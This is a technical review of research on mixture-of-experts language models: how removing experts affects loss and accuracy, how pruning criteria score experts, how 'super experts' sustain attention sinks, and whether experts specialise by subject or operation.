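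Li and colleagues attribute Qwen1.5-MoE's robustness to its greater depth and its shared expert. Mixtral has no shared expert and lost the least, so a shared expert can't be necessary for robustness. The three models' depths match their order of robustness, but the models also differ in training data, total size, expert size and the number of experts per token. Li and colleagues also suggest that Mixtral is robust because its experts may have started as copies of a single dense network and stayed similar enough to stand in for one another. Three models are too few to separate these explanations, and the results lack a matched control.

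Blocking expert 59 in layer 20 of Qwen1.5-MoE lowered the score on capitals only from 0.71 to 0.68, although it was among the most used experts for capitals, languages and birthplaces. When Li and colleagues suppressed one attention head, the mean reciprocal rank fell by 29%. In a companion experiment, forcing expert 59 to run recovered 85% of the original score. Together, these results suggest that the expert helps with these questions but isn't necessary for them.

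### An audit of four routing statistics

Li and colleagues chose experts by how often the router selected them. Engmann and colleagues tested whether this statistic, or any of three others, identifies the experts that matter. The others were the average size of an expert's output, its average routing weight when selected, and how much its output varies. The team calculated all four in advance over WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia articles.

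At a given token, Engmann and colleagues used one of the statistics to rank the experts that the router had selected. They measured the change in loss from removing only the highest-ranked expert, and then from removing only the lowest-ranked. If the statistic tracks importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should usually raise the loss more. They used fixed-routing ablation and did not remove shared experts. They ran this test at 200 tokens in each of 60 cells, one for every combination of four statistics, five layers and three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite).

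They summarised each cell by Cohen's d, the average difference between the two removals divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more at 58% of tokens, rather than the 50% expected by chance. No cell reached 0.23. Because they ran 20 tests per model, they required a p-value below 0.0025 in a standard t-test and support from a Wilcoxon test, which depends less on extreme values. No statistic met both conditions in any model.

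| Statistic | Cells with positive d, of 15 | Average d | Largest d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | 10 | 0.03 | 0.163 |
| Output size | 14 | 0.06 | 0.157 |
| Average routing weight | 8 | 0.01 | 0.129 |
| Output variability | 12 | 0.06 | 0.222 |

In the table, compiled from Engmann and colleagues' results for individual cells, output size had a positive d in 14 of 15 cells. If the cells were independent, this would happen by chance for a given statistic about once in 2,000 attempts. They may not be independent, but the pattern looks more like a very weak relationship than none. Engmann and colleagues instead describe the signs as inconsistent, as they would be if no relationship existed. Even with an average d of 0.06, using output size to pick the more important of two experts would be right only about 53% of the time.

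As a control, Engmann and colleagues repeated the test using the router's actual weight for each expert at that token. They found one signal, at OLMoE's last layer (d = 0.231, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.37, p = 0.0013), and take it as proof that the method could have detected a real effect in the other tests. But its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.019, above the control's corrected threshold of 0.01. They had dismissed a nearly identical result in Qwen1.5-MoE (d = 0.222, t-test p = 0.002) because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036. The control therefore differs less clearly from the failed statistics than they claim. It also found notably little elsewhere, given that the routing weight directly multiplies the expert's output.

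The audit is narrow. It removes one expert at one position and measures the loss on the next token, in a single kind of text. With 200 tokens per cell, the confidence intervals extend about 0.14 either side of the estimate, so the audit could easily miss small effects. Its three models select between 6.7% and 12.5% of their routed experts per token. It does not include Mixtral, which selects 25%, or any model like it.

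### Redundancy by depth

Engmann and colleagues also removed experts from OLMoE cumulatively, starting with the one with the largest routing weight, at 500 tokens per layer. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats, for four of the six layers they tested.

| Experts removed, of 8 active | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
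| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

In the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.09. In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.431 nats, multiplying perplexity by about 1.54. That increase was concentrated in a minority of tokens. The median rise was below 0.02 nats, but at one token in twenty the loss rose by more than 2.6 nats, which made the correct token less than a tenth as probable as before.

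They conclude that pruning succeeds because early layers are redundant. Removing almost any expert there is harmless, so every selection criterion appears to work. But the experiment covers only one layer at a time. When Cheng and colleagues zeroed the least active half of OLMoE's experts in every layer and throughout the text, the loss rose by 4.3 nats. Adding 0.083 nats for each of the first fifteen layers and 0.431 for the last gives only 1.7. A layer that is expendable while the rest of the network is intact can matter a great deal when the other layers are damaged too.

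The last layer is probably more sensitive partly because no later layer can compensate for a removal. Its experts also change the residual stream much more than early experts do, but the size of the change can't explain the result alone. Qwen1.5-MoE shows almost the same growth, with the removal of one expert changing the residual stream by an average of 0.011 in the first layer and 0.440 in the last, yet the control test found no signal at its last layer.

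An appendix to the audit examines how routing weights relate to the effects of Qwen1.5-MoE's experts. Experts with larger routing weights changed the residual stream more, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.74 at the five layers tested. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.) Experts that changed the residual stream more also tended to affect the final logits more, but only from layer 6 onwards, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.39. In the first layer this correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. In OLMoE, the relationship between residual stream changes and logits strengthened only at the last layer. Routing weights are therefore a much better guide to the size of an expert's contribution than to whether that contribution affects the prediction.

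Other measurements also suggest that late experts are less alike. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) plots the average outputs of experts in several models. In Qwen3 and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5, the outputs cluster closely in early layers and spread apart in late ones. Li and colleagues scored Qwen1.5-MoE's layers by how much each one's feed-forward output raised the log-probability of the right answer. The first 13 layers provided 6% of the total and the last five about half. But they calculated this score directly from the residual stream at each layer, so it doesn't count information from an early layer that a later layer needs.

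### How pruning methods score experts

Pruning methods must rank thousands of experts without testing each one. Most of them pass some sample text, called calibration data, through the model and record what the router and experts do. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, show that several popular criteria are versions of one formula:

S = (1/Nᵇ) · Σ g(x)^α · ‖E(x)‖^β

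The sum runs over the N tokens for which the router selected the expert. The result is a total when b is 0 and an average when b is 1. The exponents α and β determine whether the routing weight g(x) and the output length ‖E(x)‖ affect the result.

Suppose expert P runs for 100 tokens, always with a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 2, while expert Q runs for 10 tokens with a weight of 0.4 and an output of length 3.

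| Criterion | Calculation | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | number of tokens | 100 | 10 |
| Gate-weighted frequency (SEER) | total weight | 10 | 4 |
| Mean gate weight | average weight | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total output norm (EAN) | total length | 200 | 30 |
| Mean output norm (MAN) | average length | 2 | 3 |
| REAP | average of weight × length | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The criteria that use totals would delete Q, and those that use averages would delete P.

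A more direct approach is to measure reconstruction error, which is how much a layer's output changes when a set of experts is removed. NAEE tries every possible set and keeps the experts that best preserve the layer's output. Keeping four of Mixtral's eight experts allows 70 sets per layer, but keeping 32 of 64 allows about 1.8 billion billion, so models with many experts need a shortcut.

Criteria that use only experts' weights and output magnitudes can miss the best expert to delete, because the damage also depends on the direction of each output relative to the others. *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) demonstrates this with three equally weighted experts whose outputs are 8, 3 and 10, which average 7. Deleting the first and averaging the other two gives 6.5, the smallest change that deleting one expert can produce. If the third output is −10 instead, the weights and magnitudes stay the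 same, but the second expert becomes the best one to delete. Deleting it shifts the average, now 1/3, by only 1.3, while deleting the first shifts it by 3.8.

### Why pruning can succeed anyway

Pruning methods can work. Lasby and colleagues deleted half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2 without further training, and accuracy on code generation fell by at most 2%. This is consistent with the audit's findings, since choosing which experts to prune is a different task from choosing between two active experts at one token.

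Suppose the router selects expert M for one token in five, and removing M raises the loss by 0.01 nats on each of those tokens. It selects expert N for one token in a thousand, and removing N raises the loss by 0.05 nats on each. At a token where both run, N matters five times as much, so ranking them by selection frequency gives the wrong order. Over a whole text, though, removing M raises the average loss by 0.002 nats per token and removing N raises it by only 0.00005, so N is the better one to delete, as its lower frequency predicts. Engmann and colleagues compared only experts that were already active, which leaves out the main thing frequency measures, how often each expert is selected.

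Song and Zheng came closer to testing which experts can be pruned with the least damage. In six layers each of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash, they masked 32 experts per layer, one at a time, let the router choose replacements, and measured how much the model's predictions changed over nearly 80,000 tokens. The REAP score had a rank correlation with this change of 0.34 in the Qwen model and 0.18 in the GLM model. Their averaged version of total output norm had correlations of 0.31 and 0.10. Their own criterion, RAZOR, did no better than REAP, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.18, even though it calculates exactly how a layer's output would change after one deletion, including the effect of the replacement expert.

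These scores predict the damage from removing an expert, but only weakly. Simple statistics do seem to approximate the effect on the expert's own layer. When Liu and colleagues compared a simple score (total weight times output length) with the exact change in the layer's output, the two selected mostly the same experts, with an overlap that was usually about 95% or more and about 85% at its lowest. The difficulty seems to be mostly in predicting how later layers turn that change into a different prediction, as the Qwen1.5-MoE correlations also suggest.

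Weak predictions can add up when a method makes thousands of choices, so the criteria are not all interchangeable. Liu and colleagues removed a quarter of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts using several criteria, all calibrated on ordinary web text. The table shows the proportion of test questions the pruned models got right.

| Criterion | Coding (EvalPlus) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Multiple choice, average |
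|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0.871 | 0.923 | 0.737 |
| Frequency of use | 0.000 | 0.904 | 0.732 |
| REAP | 0.599 | 0.879 | 0.721 |
| Mean output norm | 0.868 | 0.937 | 0.727 |

Pruning by frequency destroyed the model's coding ability, while pruning by mean output norm preserved almost all of it, even though frequency pruning gave better multiple-choice scores. Coding probably collapsed because web text rarely uses the experts that matter for code, so frequency pruning removed them. When Liu and colleagues calibrated on code instead, the frequency-pruned model scored 0.862 on coding. A later section covers pruning that deliberately targets a domain.

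The choice of criterion matters more as more experts are deleted. The intact GLM-4.7-Flash averages 44.8 on the nine tests that Song and Zheng used. After they deleted a quarter of its experts, it scored 40.4 with frequency, 42.4 with REAP and 44.5 with RAZOR. After they deleted half, the scores were 27.9, 34.5 and 40.1. With half its experts deleted, the model solved no competition mathematics problems with frequency but 30.8% with RAZOR, close to the intact model's 31.7%. In Mixtral, which the audit did not cover, *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs* (2025) reports that random deletion did worse than the best criteria and that the gap grew as more experts were deleted.

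These results count against part of the audit's explanation. Redundancy can make mild pruning in a few layers look harmless under any criterion, but it can't explain why one criterion preserves coding ability and another eliminates it in the same model at the same level of pruning.

### Attempts at better predictors

Better prediction of single removals probably doesn't explain RAZOR's success, since its correlations were no higher than REAP's. RAZOR may choose better sets of experts, but Song and Zheng's own comparisons are mixed. Accounting for how the surviving experts' weights change brought the pruned GLM model's predictions 0.6% to 5.6% closer to the original's, depending on how many experts they removed, but made the Qwen model's predictions 7.1% to 11.8% worse. Estimating the effect of removing one expert more accurately therefore doesn't necessarily help when removing thousands together.

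*FN-Prune* (2026) scores an expert by how much removing it would change the normalised vector that the next part of the model reads. Unlike output length alone, this score accounts for the rest of the residual stream. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) briefly trains a small add-on to the model, ranks the experts by how the router responds, then discards the add-on and prunes the original model.

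The most consistent evidence that a criterion works is for individual neurons rather than whole experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranks the neurons inside routed experts and compares removing the lowest-ranked with removing the same number at random. Removing the lowest-ranked 10% did less harm than random removal in 53 of 54 combinations of model and task, with an average advantage of 1.3 to 5.7 points depending on the model. At 25%, it did less harm in 52 of 54, and the average advantage was 5.4 to 41.9 points. An expert can contain both dispensable and important neurons, which might be one reason scores for whole experts predict so poorly. But this experiment removed large sets of neurons, so it doesn't show that the ranking predicts the effect of removing a single neuron.

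*BASE* (2026) avoids corpus averages by calculating, while the model is running, how much leaving out each expert would change a layer's output for the current tokens. It then keeps the experts whose omission would change that output most. This supplies the token-by-token information that Engmann and colleagues found missing from pruning statistics. In the experiments above, however, the change in one layer's output was a poor guide to the change in the model's prediction.

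## Why can removing a few experts break the whole model?

Removing an expert usually does little harm, but a few experts are exceptions. Removing three particular experts from the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B makes the model repeat itself until it reaches its output limit. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, call such experts "super experts" and trace their importance to the attention mechanism. Removing them damages almost everything the model does, so a researcher who unknowingly removes one can mistake general damage for the loss of a particular skill.

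### How to identify a super expert

An expert's last step is the down-projection, a matrix that turns its internal activations into a vector for the residual stream. Su and colleagues run sample text through a model and record the largest absolute value each expert produces at this step. An expert counts as a super expert if its maximum is above both the 99.5th percentile for the whole model and a tenth of the highest maximum, and it is in a layer where massive activations form. Massive activations are single values in the residual stream that can be 100,000 times larger than the others.

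| Model | Experts | Super experts | Four largest outputs | A tenth of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 3 | 744, 540, 430, 63.5 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15,677 | 10 | 616, 536, 171, 143 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1,782 | 2 | 1,424, 462, 112.5, 89.5 | 142.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 1 | 5,600, 302, 286, 258 | 560 |

(The totals for the two DeepSeek models include shared experts, and they only add up if one counts the models' few dense layers as though they contained experts too.)

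In Qwen3, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the super experts' outputs are far enough above the rest that the exact thresholds hardly matter. The counts stayed the same when the researchers varied the percentile threshold from 95 to 99.9 and lowered the other threshold to 7% of the maximum. DeepSeek-R1, which they left out of this check, is less clear-cut because its tenth-largest output, 67.0, is only slightly above the threshold of 61.6. Five of its ten super experts are shared experts.

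The condition about layers excludes some experts with large outputs near the end of the network. Removing three of these from Qwen3's last layer raised its perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71. The last-layer experts with large outputs also vary with the text, while the super experts stay the same.

### From an extreme output to an attention sink

In Qwen3, the process starts with the first token of a text. The router in layer 1 gives expert 68 an exceptionally high score for this token, and the expert adds a very large number to one position in the token's vector. Expert 92 in layer 2 and expert 82 in layer 3 make that number larger, and it stays in the residual stream through nearly all the later layers. When Su and colleagues removed all three experts, these massive activations disappeared.

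They also traced each expert's extreme output to a single weight in its down-projection. All three weights write to position 940 of the 2,048 numbers in the token's vector. Deleting only these three weights, out of 30 billion, also made the model repeat itself.

Dense models have massive activations too, with an early feed-forward block doing the work of the super experts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, used such models to explain why the spike forms on the first token. That token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so the early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text. The map turns its vector towards a direction s that the feed-forward block amplifies strongly. Since the block multiplies two projections of its input together, its output at the affected positions is roughly

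λ(s · h)²

where h is the normalised input and λ is a very large constant. Doubling the match with s therefore quadruples the output. In the seven models they tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary set off a spike when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also do so later in a text.

Before each attention layer, the model normalises every token's vector, rescaling it to a standard length. If a vector has 2,048 numbers, all about 1 in size except for one of 700, rescaling reduces the large number to about 45 and the others to about 0.06. Two tokens with the same spike therefore give the attention layer almost the same input, whatever words they represent.

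Attention heads can put spare attention on this constant input. A head weights the current and earlier tokens with a softmax, so the weights must add up to 1 even if no token contains anything useful. Many heads put most of the weight on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the sink's value vector, which the head would copy from it, is close to zero. Attention to the sink therefore adds almost nothing, so the head can reduce its output by putting more weight there.

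Suppose the sink has an attention score of 5 and ten other tokens have scores of 0. The sink gets 94% of the attention, and the other ten share 6%. If the sink's score falls to 0, the other ten get 91%, and the head adds about 14 times as much of their content to the residual stream. With similar changes in many heads and layers, the rest of the network would receive inputs quite unlike those in training.

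This is close to what happens in Qwen3. When Su and colleagues removed its super experts, the attention given to the first token fell by about 90% or more across the layers. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) checked whether any change of this size would have the same effect. They removed only the position in expert 68's output that carries the spike, and only at the first three tokens. From layer 3 onwards, the sink lost two thirds of its attention. A random change of the same size moved much less attention. This is good evidence that the spike sustains the sink, though they measured attention rather than wrong answers.

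### How much damage the removals do

Su and colleagues measured the damage by skipping the super experts whenever the router selected them. As controls, they skipped the same number of randomly chosen experts, either from the whole model or from the same layers as the super experts. The table gives average scores with the same-layer control.

| Model | Tests | Intact | Super experts removed | Random experts removed | Perplexity, intact → super experts removed |
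|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | nine general | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.21 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | nine general | 60.27 | 43.90 | 60.18 | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | nine general | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.68 | 3.84 → 6.23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking mode | five reasoning | 69.37 | 4.02 | 68.97 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | five reasoning | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.51 | 3.33 → 5.18 |

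In the reasoning tests, DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on a programming test and on two years of the AIME, a mathematics competition. On GPQA, a set of four-choice science questions, it scored 5%. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. One of its answers to a mathematics problem quickly broke down into a long run of the word "the".

The control for DeepSeek-R1 is weaker than those for the other models. Half of DeepSeek-R1's super experts are shared experts. The control removes the same number of experts from the same layers, but doesn't match whether they are shared. In the early DeepSeekMoE test, removing the shared expert did severe damage even when an extra routed expert replaced it. Some of DeepSeek-R1's collapse may therefore come from losing five shared experts, regardless of how large their outputs are. The other models don't have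 this problem because all their super experts are routed.

### Why perplexity can miss the collapse

The size of the increase in perplexity is a poor guide to how much of a model's ability remains. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, or by 0.44 nats per token, yet the model could no longer finish a solution. Qwen3's perplexity rose almost sevenfold, and its reasoning scores collapsed to a level similar to DeepSeek-R1's.

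The mismatch arises partly because a perplexity test supplies the correct preceding text at every step. Even if the damaged model would have chosen a wrong word, it predicts the next one from the correct text. When the model writes its own answer, the wrong word stays in the input and can lead to more mistakes. Suppose a damaged model has a 1% chance at each token of making a mistake that ruins the answer. It will finish a 5-token answer without such a mistake about 95% of the time, but a 300-token solution only about 5% of the time.

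Ali and colleagues found a mismatch between perplexity and accuracy even with short multiple-choice questions. When they removed expert 54 from layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy over nine tests was 5.17 points lower than when they removed another expert from that layer, while perplexity was 9.76 instead of 9.45. A study of expert removal should therefore include ordinary tasks, at least one of which requires long generated answers.

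Measuring an ablation at a single token, as Engmann and colleagues did, has a similar weakness. A super expert's most important output usually comes at the first token. Removing the expert only at a later token would leave the sink in place and could make the expert appear unimportant.

### Why a fall in mathematics does not reveal mathematics experts

Su and colleagues emphasise the effect on mathematical reasoning. Qwen3's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 53%, from 89.61 to 42.38. Its scores on the other eight tests, which are all multiple-choice, fell by 4% to 34%. A researcher might conclude from these scores alone that the three experts specialise in mathematics.

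But the percentages are not comparable, because guessing scores close to zero on GSM8K and about 50% on a test with two choices. The table shows the results after subtracting the score expected from guessing.

| Test | Guessing | Intact | Super experts removed | Share of the score above guessing that was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 25 | 59.63 | 39.31 | 59% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 89.61 | 42.38 | 53% |
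| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50 | 88.72 | 70.73 | 46% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25 | 77.82 | 56.03 | 41% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 50 | 70.56 | 62.12 | 41% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50 | 79.33 | 72.52 | 23% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 79.50 | 76.05 | 6% |

By this measure, Qwen3 lost more of its ability to choose a plausible continuation of an everyday scene than of its mathematical ability. The same correction changes the order in the other two models. DeepSeek-V2-Lite lost 74% on GSM8K but 80% on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. Mixtral lost 58% on GSM8K and 73% on WinoGrande.

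Answer length also matters. GSM8K was the only one of the nine tests that required the model to write out a solution, which gave errors more chances to accumulate. Mathematics tests are often the most sensitive to general damage because one wrong step can spoil a long solution. In thinking mode, where Qwen3 writes much longer answers, its programming score fell from 43.90 to zero.

A model's super experts don't depend on the subject of the text either. Su and colleagues found essentially the same ones with English web pages, encyclopedia articles, Chinese exam questions, mathematics problems, computer code, and legal and medical texts. Four versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the base model to those later trained to follow instructions or reason at length, have the same three super experts. These experts would probably vary more if they were important because they had learned to solve mathematics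 problems.

An expert could still both sustain the attention sink and do some mathematics, since super experts also process ordinary tokens. But the single-weight experiment is evidence against the loss of that mathematical work being what causes the collapse. Deleting one weight from each expert leaves nearly all of its other computation intact, yet the model still got stuck in a loop when asked to solve 3x + 7 = 25. That was an example rather than a scored test, so it doesn't rule out these experts having a smaller role in mathematics.

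Su and colleagues suggest instead that super experts help the model recognise where a text should end. They trained a tool for finding interpretable features on a layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a small dense model. The features most closely linked to its extreme weights responded strongly to the marker that ends a text. This could explain the endless repetition, but the evidence is indirect. Sun and colleagues found that punctuation and line breaks can produce spikes because of how the early layers process them. An end marker might do so for similar reasons, so the features may simply identify tokens with spikes.

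### Replications and exceptions

Two teams have confirmed parts of the original finding with different methods. Ali and colleagues found both of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's super experts and removed them by masked routing. Accuracy was then 57.97, compared with 66.83 when they removed two other experts from the same layers. This 8.86-point gap was larger than the 5.96 points the model lost when they used a better selection method to delete half of all its routed experts. The experts that replaced the super experts therefore could not make up for their loss.

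This also explains why pruning by frequency of use worked so badly on that model. It was the only tested criterion that deleted expert 54 in layer 3. Restoring this one expert raised accuracy by more than 5 points in each of two runs, closing 91% and 83% of the gap to the better method.

Aleksandrov and colleagues found that Qwen3's super experts also process few tokens, each receiving between 0.1 and 1.3 times an average expert's share. They tested versions of the model adapted to label online comments, by rewriting the instructions or by adding learned vectors to the input or to each attention layer. When they removed the least-used half of the experts, two versions gave no readable answers. When they removed equally many experts but spared the super experts, those two versions scored 0.803 and 0.768 out of 1, close to the 0.816 and 0.805 they scored with all experts intact.

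Not every mixture-of-experts model has super experts. Ali and colleagues found none in OLMoE or Moonlight. Values in OLMoE's residual stream are about 100 times smaller than those in DeepSeek-V2-Lite's, and Moonlight's activations grow smoothly from layer to layer. A version of the test that allows for OLMoE's smaller scale picked out expert 9 in layer 1. Removing that expert lowered accuracy by only 0.17 points, within the margin of error, so an expert can have unusually large outputs without being essential.

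The clearest exception is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each of its attention heads has a learned sink, an extra score in the softmax that lets the head give weight to no token. The model still has a massive activation on the first token. Expert 5 in layer 6 appears to create it, and expert 5 in layer 17 appears to cancel it. Their largest outputs are around 43,000 and 54,000, far larger than any in Qwen3. Yet when Aleksandrov and colleagues removed both experts, the unadapted model's score on the comment task rose from 0.631 to 0.660. Removing Qwen3's three super experts reduced its score on the same task from 0.466 to 0.328, the score a model would get by assigning no labels.

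Part of the first token's lost attention moved to gpt-oss's learned sinks. This supports the view that Qwen3 breaks because its heads have no alternative sink for spare attention. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the two models differ in many other ways. The task also requires only brief reasoning and a short answer from gpt-oss, so it may not reveal the damage that a long mathematics problem would.

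Even Qwen3 can lose its dependence on super experts without any change to its weights. One set of learned vectors, added at every attention layer, removed the spike and the sink. It also raised the score on the comment task to 0.807, and removing the super experts then lowered the score only to 0.803. But the vectors damaged the model outside that task, increasing its perplexity on encyclopedia text from about 7 to 275. Two more sets, trained the same way from different random starting points, left all three super experts active. So the experts' importance depends partly on the context in which the model runs.

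Training a model with a different design can prevent the dependence from forming. Sun and colleagues trained dense 7-billion-parameter models with several designs. Adding a normalisation step after each block of the standard model reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, with almost as many attention sinks and slightly better perplexity. Replacing normalisation with a function that limits each number separately reduced the largest activation to 153 but made sinks more common, so sinks can exist without massive activations. Gated attention, in which each head can scale down its own output according to the current token, almost eliminated both sinks and massive activations with little effect on perplexity.

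Developers have also tried to suppress massive activations in mixture-of-experts models. LongCat-Flash was trained with an extra penalty for this purpose, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). The removal experiments cover models as large as DeepSeek-R1, but none tests a mixture-of-experts model with gated attention. Such a model may have no super experts, or its largest outputs may be as dispensable as those in gpt-oss.

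### Screening for super experts in a localisation study

Suppose a researcher removes the 50 routed experts that DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses most for mathematics, including expert 54 in layer 3, and mathematics scores fall sharply. A random set of 50 from the model's 1,664 routed experts has only a 3% chance of containing that expert, so removing a random set as a control will probably do little damage. The result would appear to link the 50 experts to mathematics, even if most of the damage came from one expert with no special connection to the subject.

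To prevent this, the researcher can record every expert's largest output before choosing which ones to remove. Aleksandrov and colleagues needed only 32 passages of 2,048 tokens to recover the three in Qwen3. The sample must include the beginning of each text, and the chat format if the study uses it, because the format can move the spike. In Qwen3, the spike moves from the first token to the second, which marks whose turn it is to speak. If the software runs all the experts in a layer as one operation, the researcher has to measure their outputs inside that operation. The search should also include shared experts.

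An unusually large output is only a reason to test an expert further, as OLMoE and gpt-oss show. The next step is to remove each candidate alone and compare the effect with that of removing another expert of the same type from the same layer. Because Qwen3's super experts produce the spike together, it is also useful to remove the candidates as a group. Suitable measurements are the attention given to the first token, accuracy on unrelated tasks and the share of long answers that become repetitive or unreadable.

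If the suspected super experts prove important, the researcher can repeat the original experiment but leave them in place, removing other experts chosen by the same criterion so that the total removed stays the same. If the drop in mathematics disappears, the super experts caused it; otherwise it needs another explanation, possibly specialisation.

Existing results are sometimes enough for a rough check of whether pruning removed the super experts. When Liu and colleagues pruned Qwen3-30B-A3B by frequency of use, its coding score fell to zero but its GSM8K score hardly changed. Losing all three super experts should have damaged both scores, so the loss of experts that matter for code is still the better explanation.

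## What do experts specialise in?

Researchers have proposed four main answers. Experts may specialise in subjects such as biology or computer code, in narrow operations such as closing a bracket, or in bundles of small, mostly unrelated features. The fourth answer is that the router groups tokens with similar vectors, and that these groups need not match any human category. Most of the evidence comes from observing which experts run and what they add to the residual stream, not from removing them. But each answer implies a different result from removing one expert.

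### Subjects

Muennighoff and colleagues measure an expert's domain specialisation as the share of a domain's tokens that use it:

domain specialisation(E, D) = N(E, D) / N(D)

Here N(D) is the number of tokens from domain D, and N(E, D) is the number of those for which expert E is among the top k. If the router used all experts equally regardless of subject, every expert would score 12.5% in OLMoE and 25% in Mixtral. Many OLMoE experts were far from that baseline on specialised text. One expert in the first layer ran for nearly 100% of tokens from scientific papers. On general web text, OLMoE used its experts much more evenly.

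Each of Mixtral's experts received close to 25% of tokens in every layer and domain. Jiang and colleagues, who built Mixtral, had also found no obvious link between topic and choice of expert. Muennighoff and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, suspect that Mixtral's experts stayed alike because they began as copies of one dense network. The small number of experts, eight per layer, may also matter, since each has to handle more kinds of text.

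Muennighoff and colleagues point out that an expert with a score of 0% can be removed without affecting that domain. This is true if the score is exactly zero, but a high score doesn't show that removing the expert would hurt performance on the domain. The effect of removing an expert also depends on the damage at each token that uses it, which could be close to zero if load balancing sent tokens to it or if other experts can do the same work. *What Gets Activated* (2026) therefore separates "domain experts", which the router preferentially selects for a subject, from "driver experts", which significantly change performance on a subject when disturbed.

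The score is also a poor guide to which tokens the expert mostly processes. The scientific papers in this comparison made up only about 0.5% of OLMoE's training tokens. If an expert processed all of those tokens and 12.5% of the rest, only about 4% of its tokens would come from the papers. Removing it might therefore mostly harm the model's performance on other text.

Even when an expert runs, it may contribute little. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured contributions in Qwen3-30B-A3B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Because a layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, the strength of each active feature splits exactly into a part from each expert:

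feature strength = Σ gⱼ (w · uⱼ) + constant

Here gⱼ is expert j's routing weight, uⱼ is its output, and w is the direction that the feature reads. In layer 30, the expert with the most routing weight received 23% of it on average, but the largest contributor to a feature, which may be a different expert, supplied 51% of the positive contributions.

This method also suggests that experts may specialise in subjects narrower than "code" or "mathematics". For about 62% of the layer's roughly one million features, exactly one expert supplied at least a fifth of the feature's strength on average. A language model then described the features that each expert dominated. One expert's features mostly concerned Java and Android programming, and another's concerned the visible parts of websites. Geometry had a different expert from arithmetic and polynomials.

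Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, looked for experts that run often on mathematics questions, especially on the tokens that matter most to the model's loss. In each of ten models, they tripled the routing weight of the top-ranked expert, and accuracy on a sample of mathematics questions improved by 3% to 45%. This shows that changing one expert's weight can help with mathematics, but not that the model needs that expert. Because the comparison is with the unmodified model, it also does not show whether boosting another equally active expert would have helped as much.

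### Narrow operations

Herbst and colleagues argue that each expert performs a small linguistic or semantic task, rather than specialising in a subject or simply detecting particular tokens. Their main example is expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer, which closes brackets in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting mathematics. Such an expert may work in only one kind of text, but it performs one operation there rather than representing the whole subject.

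They first studied neurons with sparse probing, a method that tests how widely information about a concept is spread across a network. For each of 58 concepts, such as "verb" or "inside a fraction", they collected up to 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They picked the k neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples, then trained a classifier on those neurons alone, with k ranging from 1 to 64. If a classifier using one neuron works nearly as well as one using 64, the information is concentrated in that neuron.

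The classifiers' scores, like many in this area, are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of selected items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that are selected). Single neurons scored higher in the six mixture-of-experts models than in comparable dense models. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses several times as many parameters per token. But for each concept, Herbst and colleagues report the best result from any expert or dense block. OLMoE has 1,024 experts and OLMo-7B has 32 blocks, so OLMoE had many more chances of a high score.

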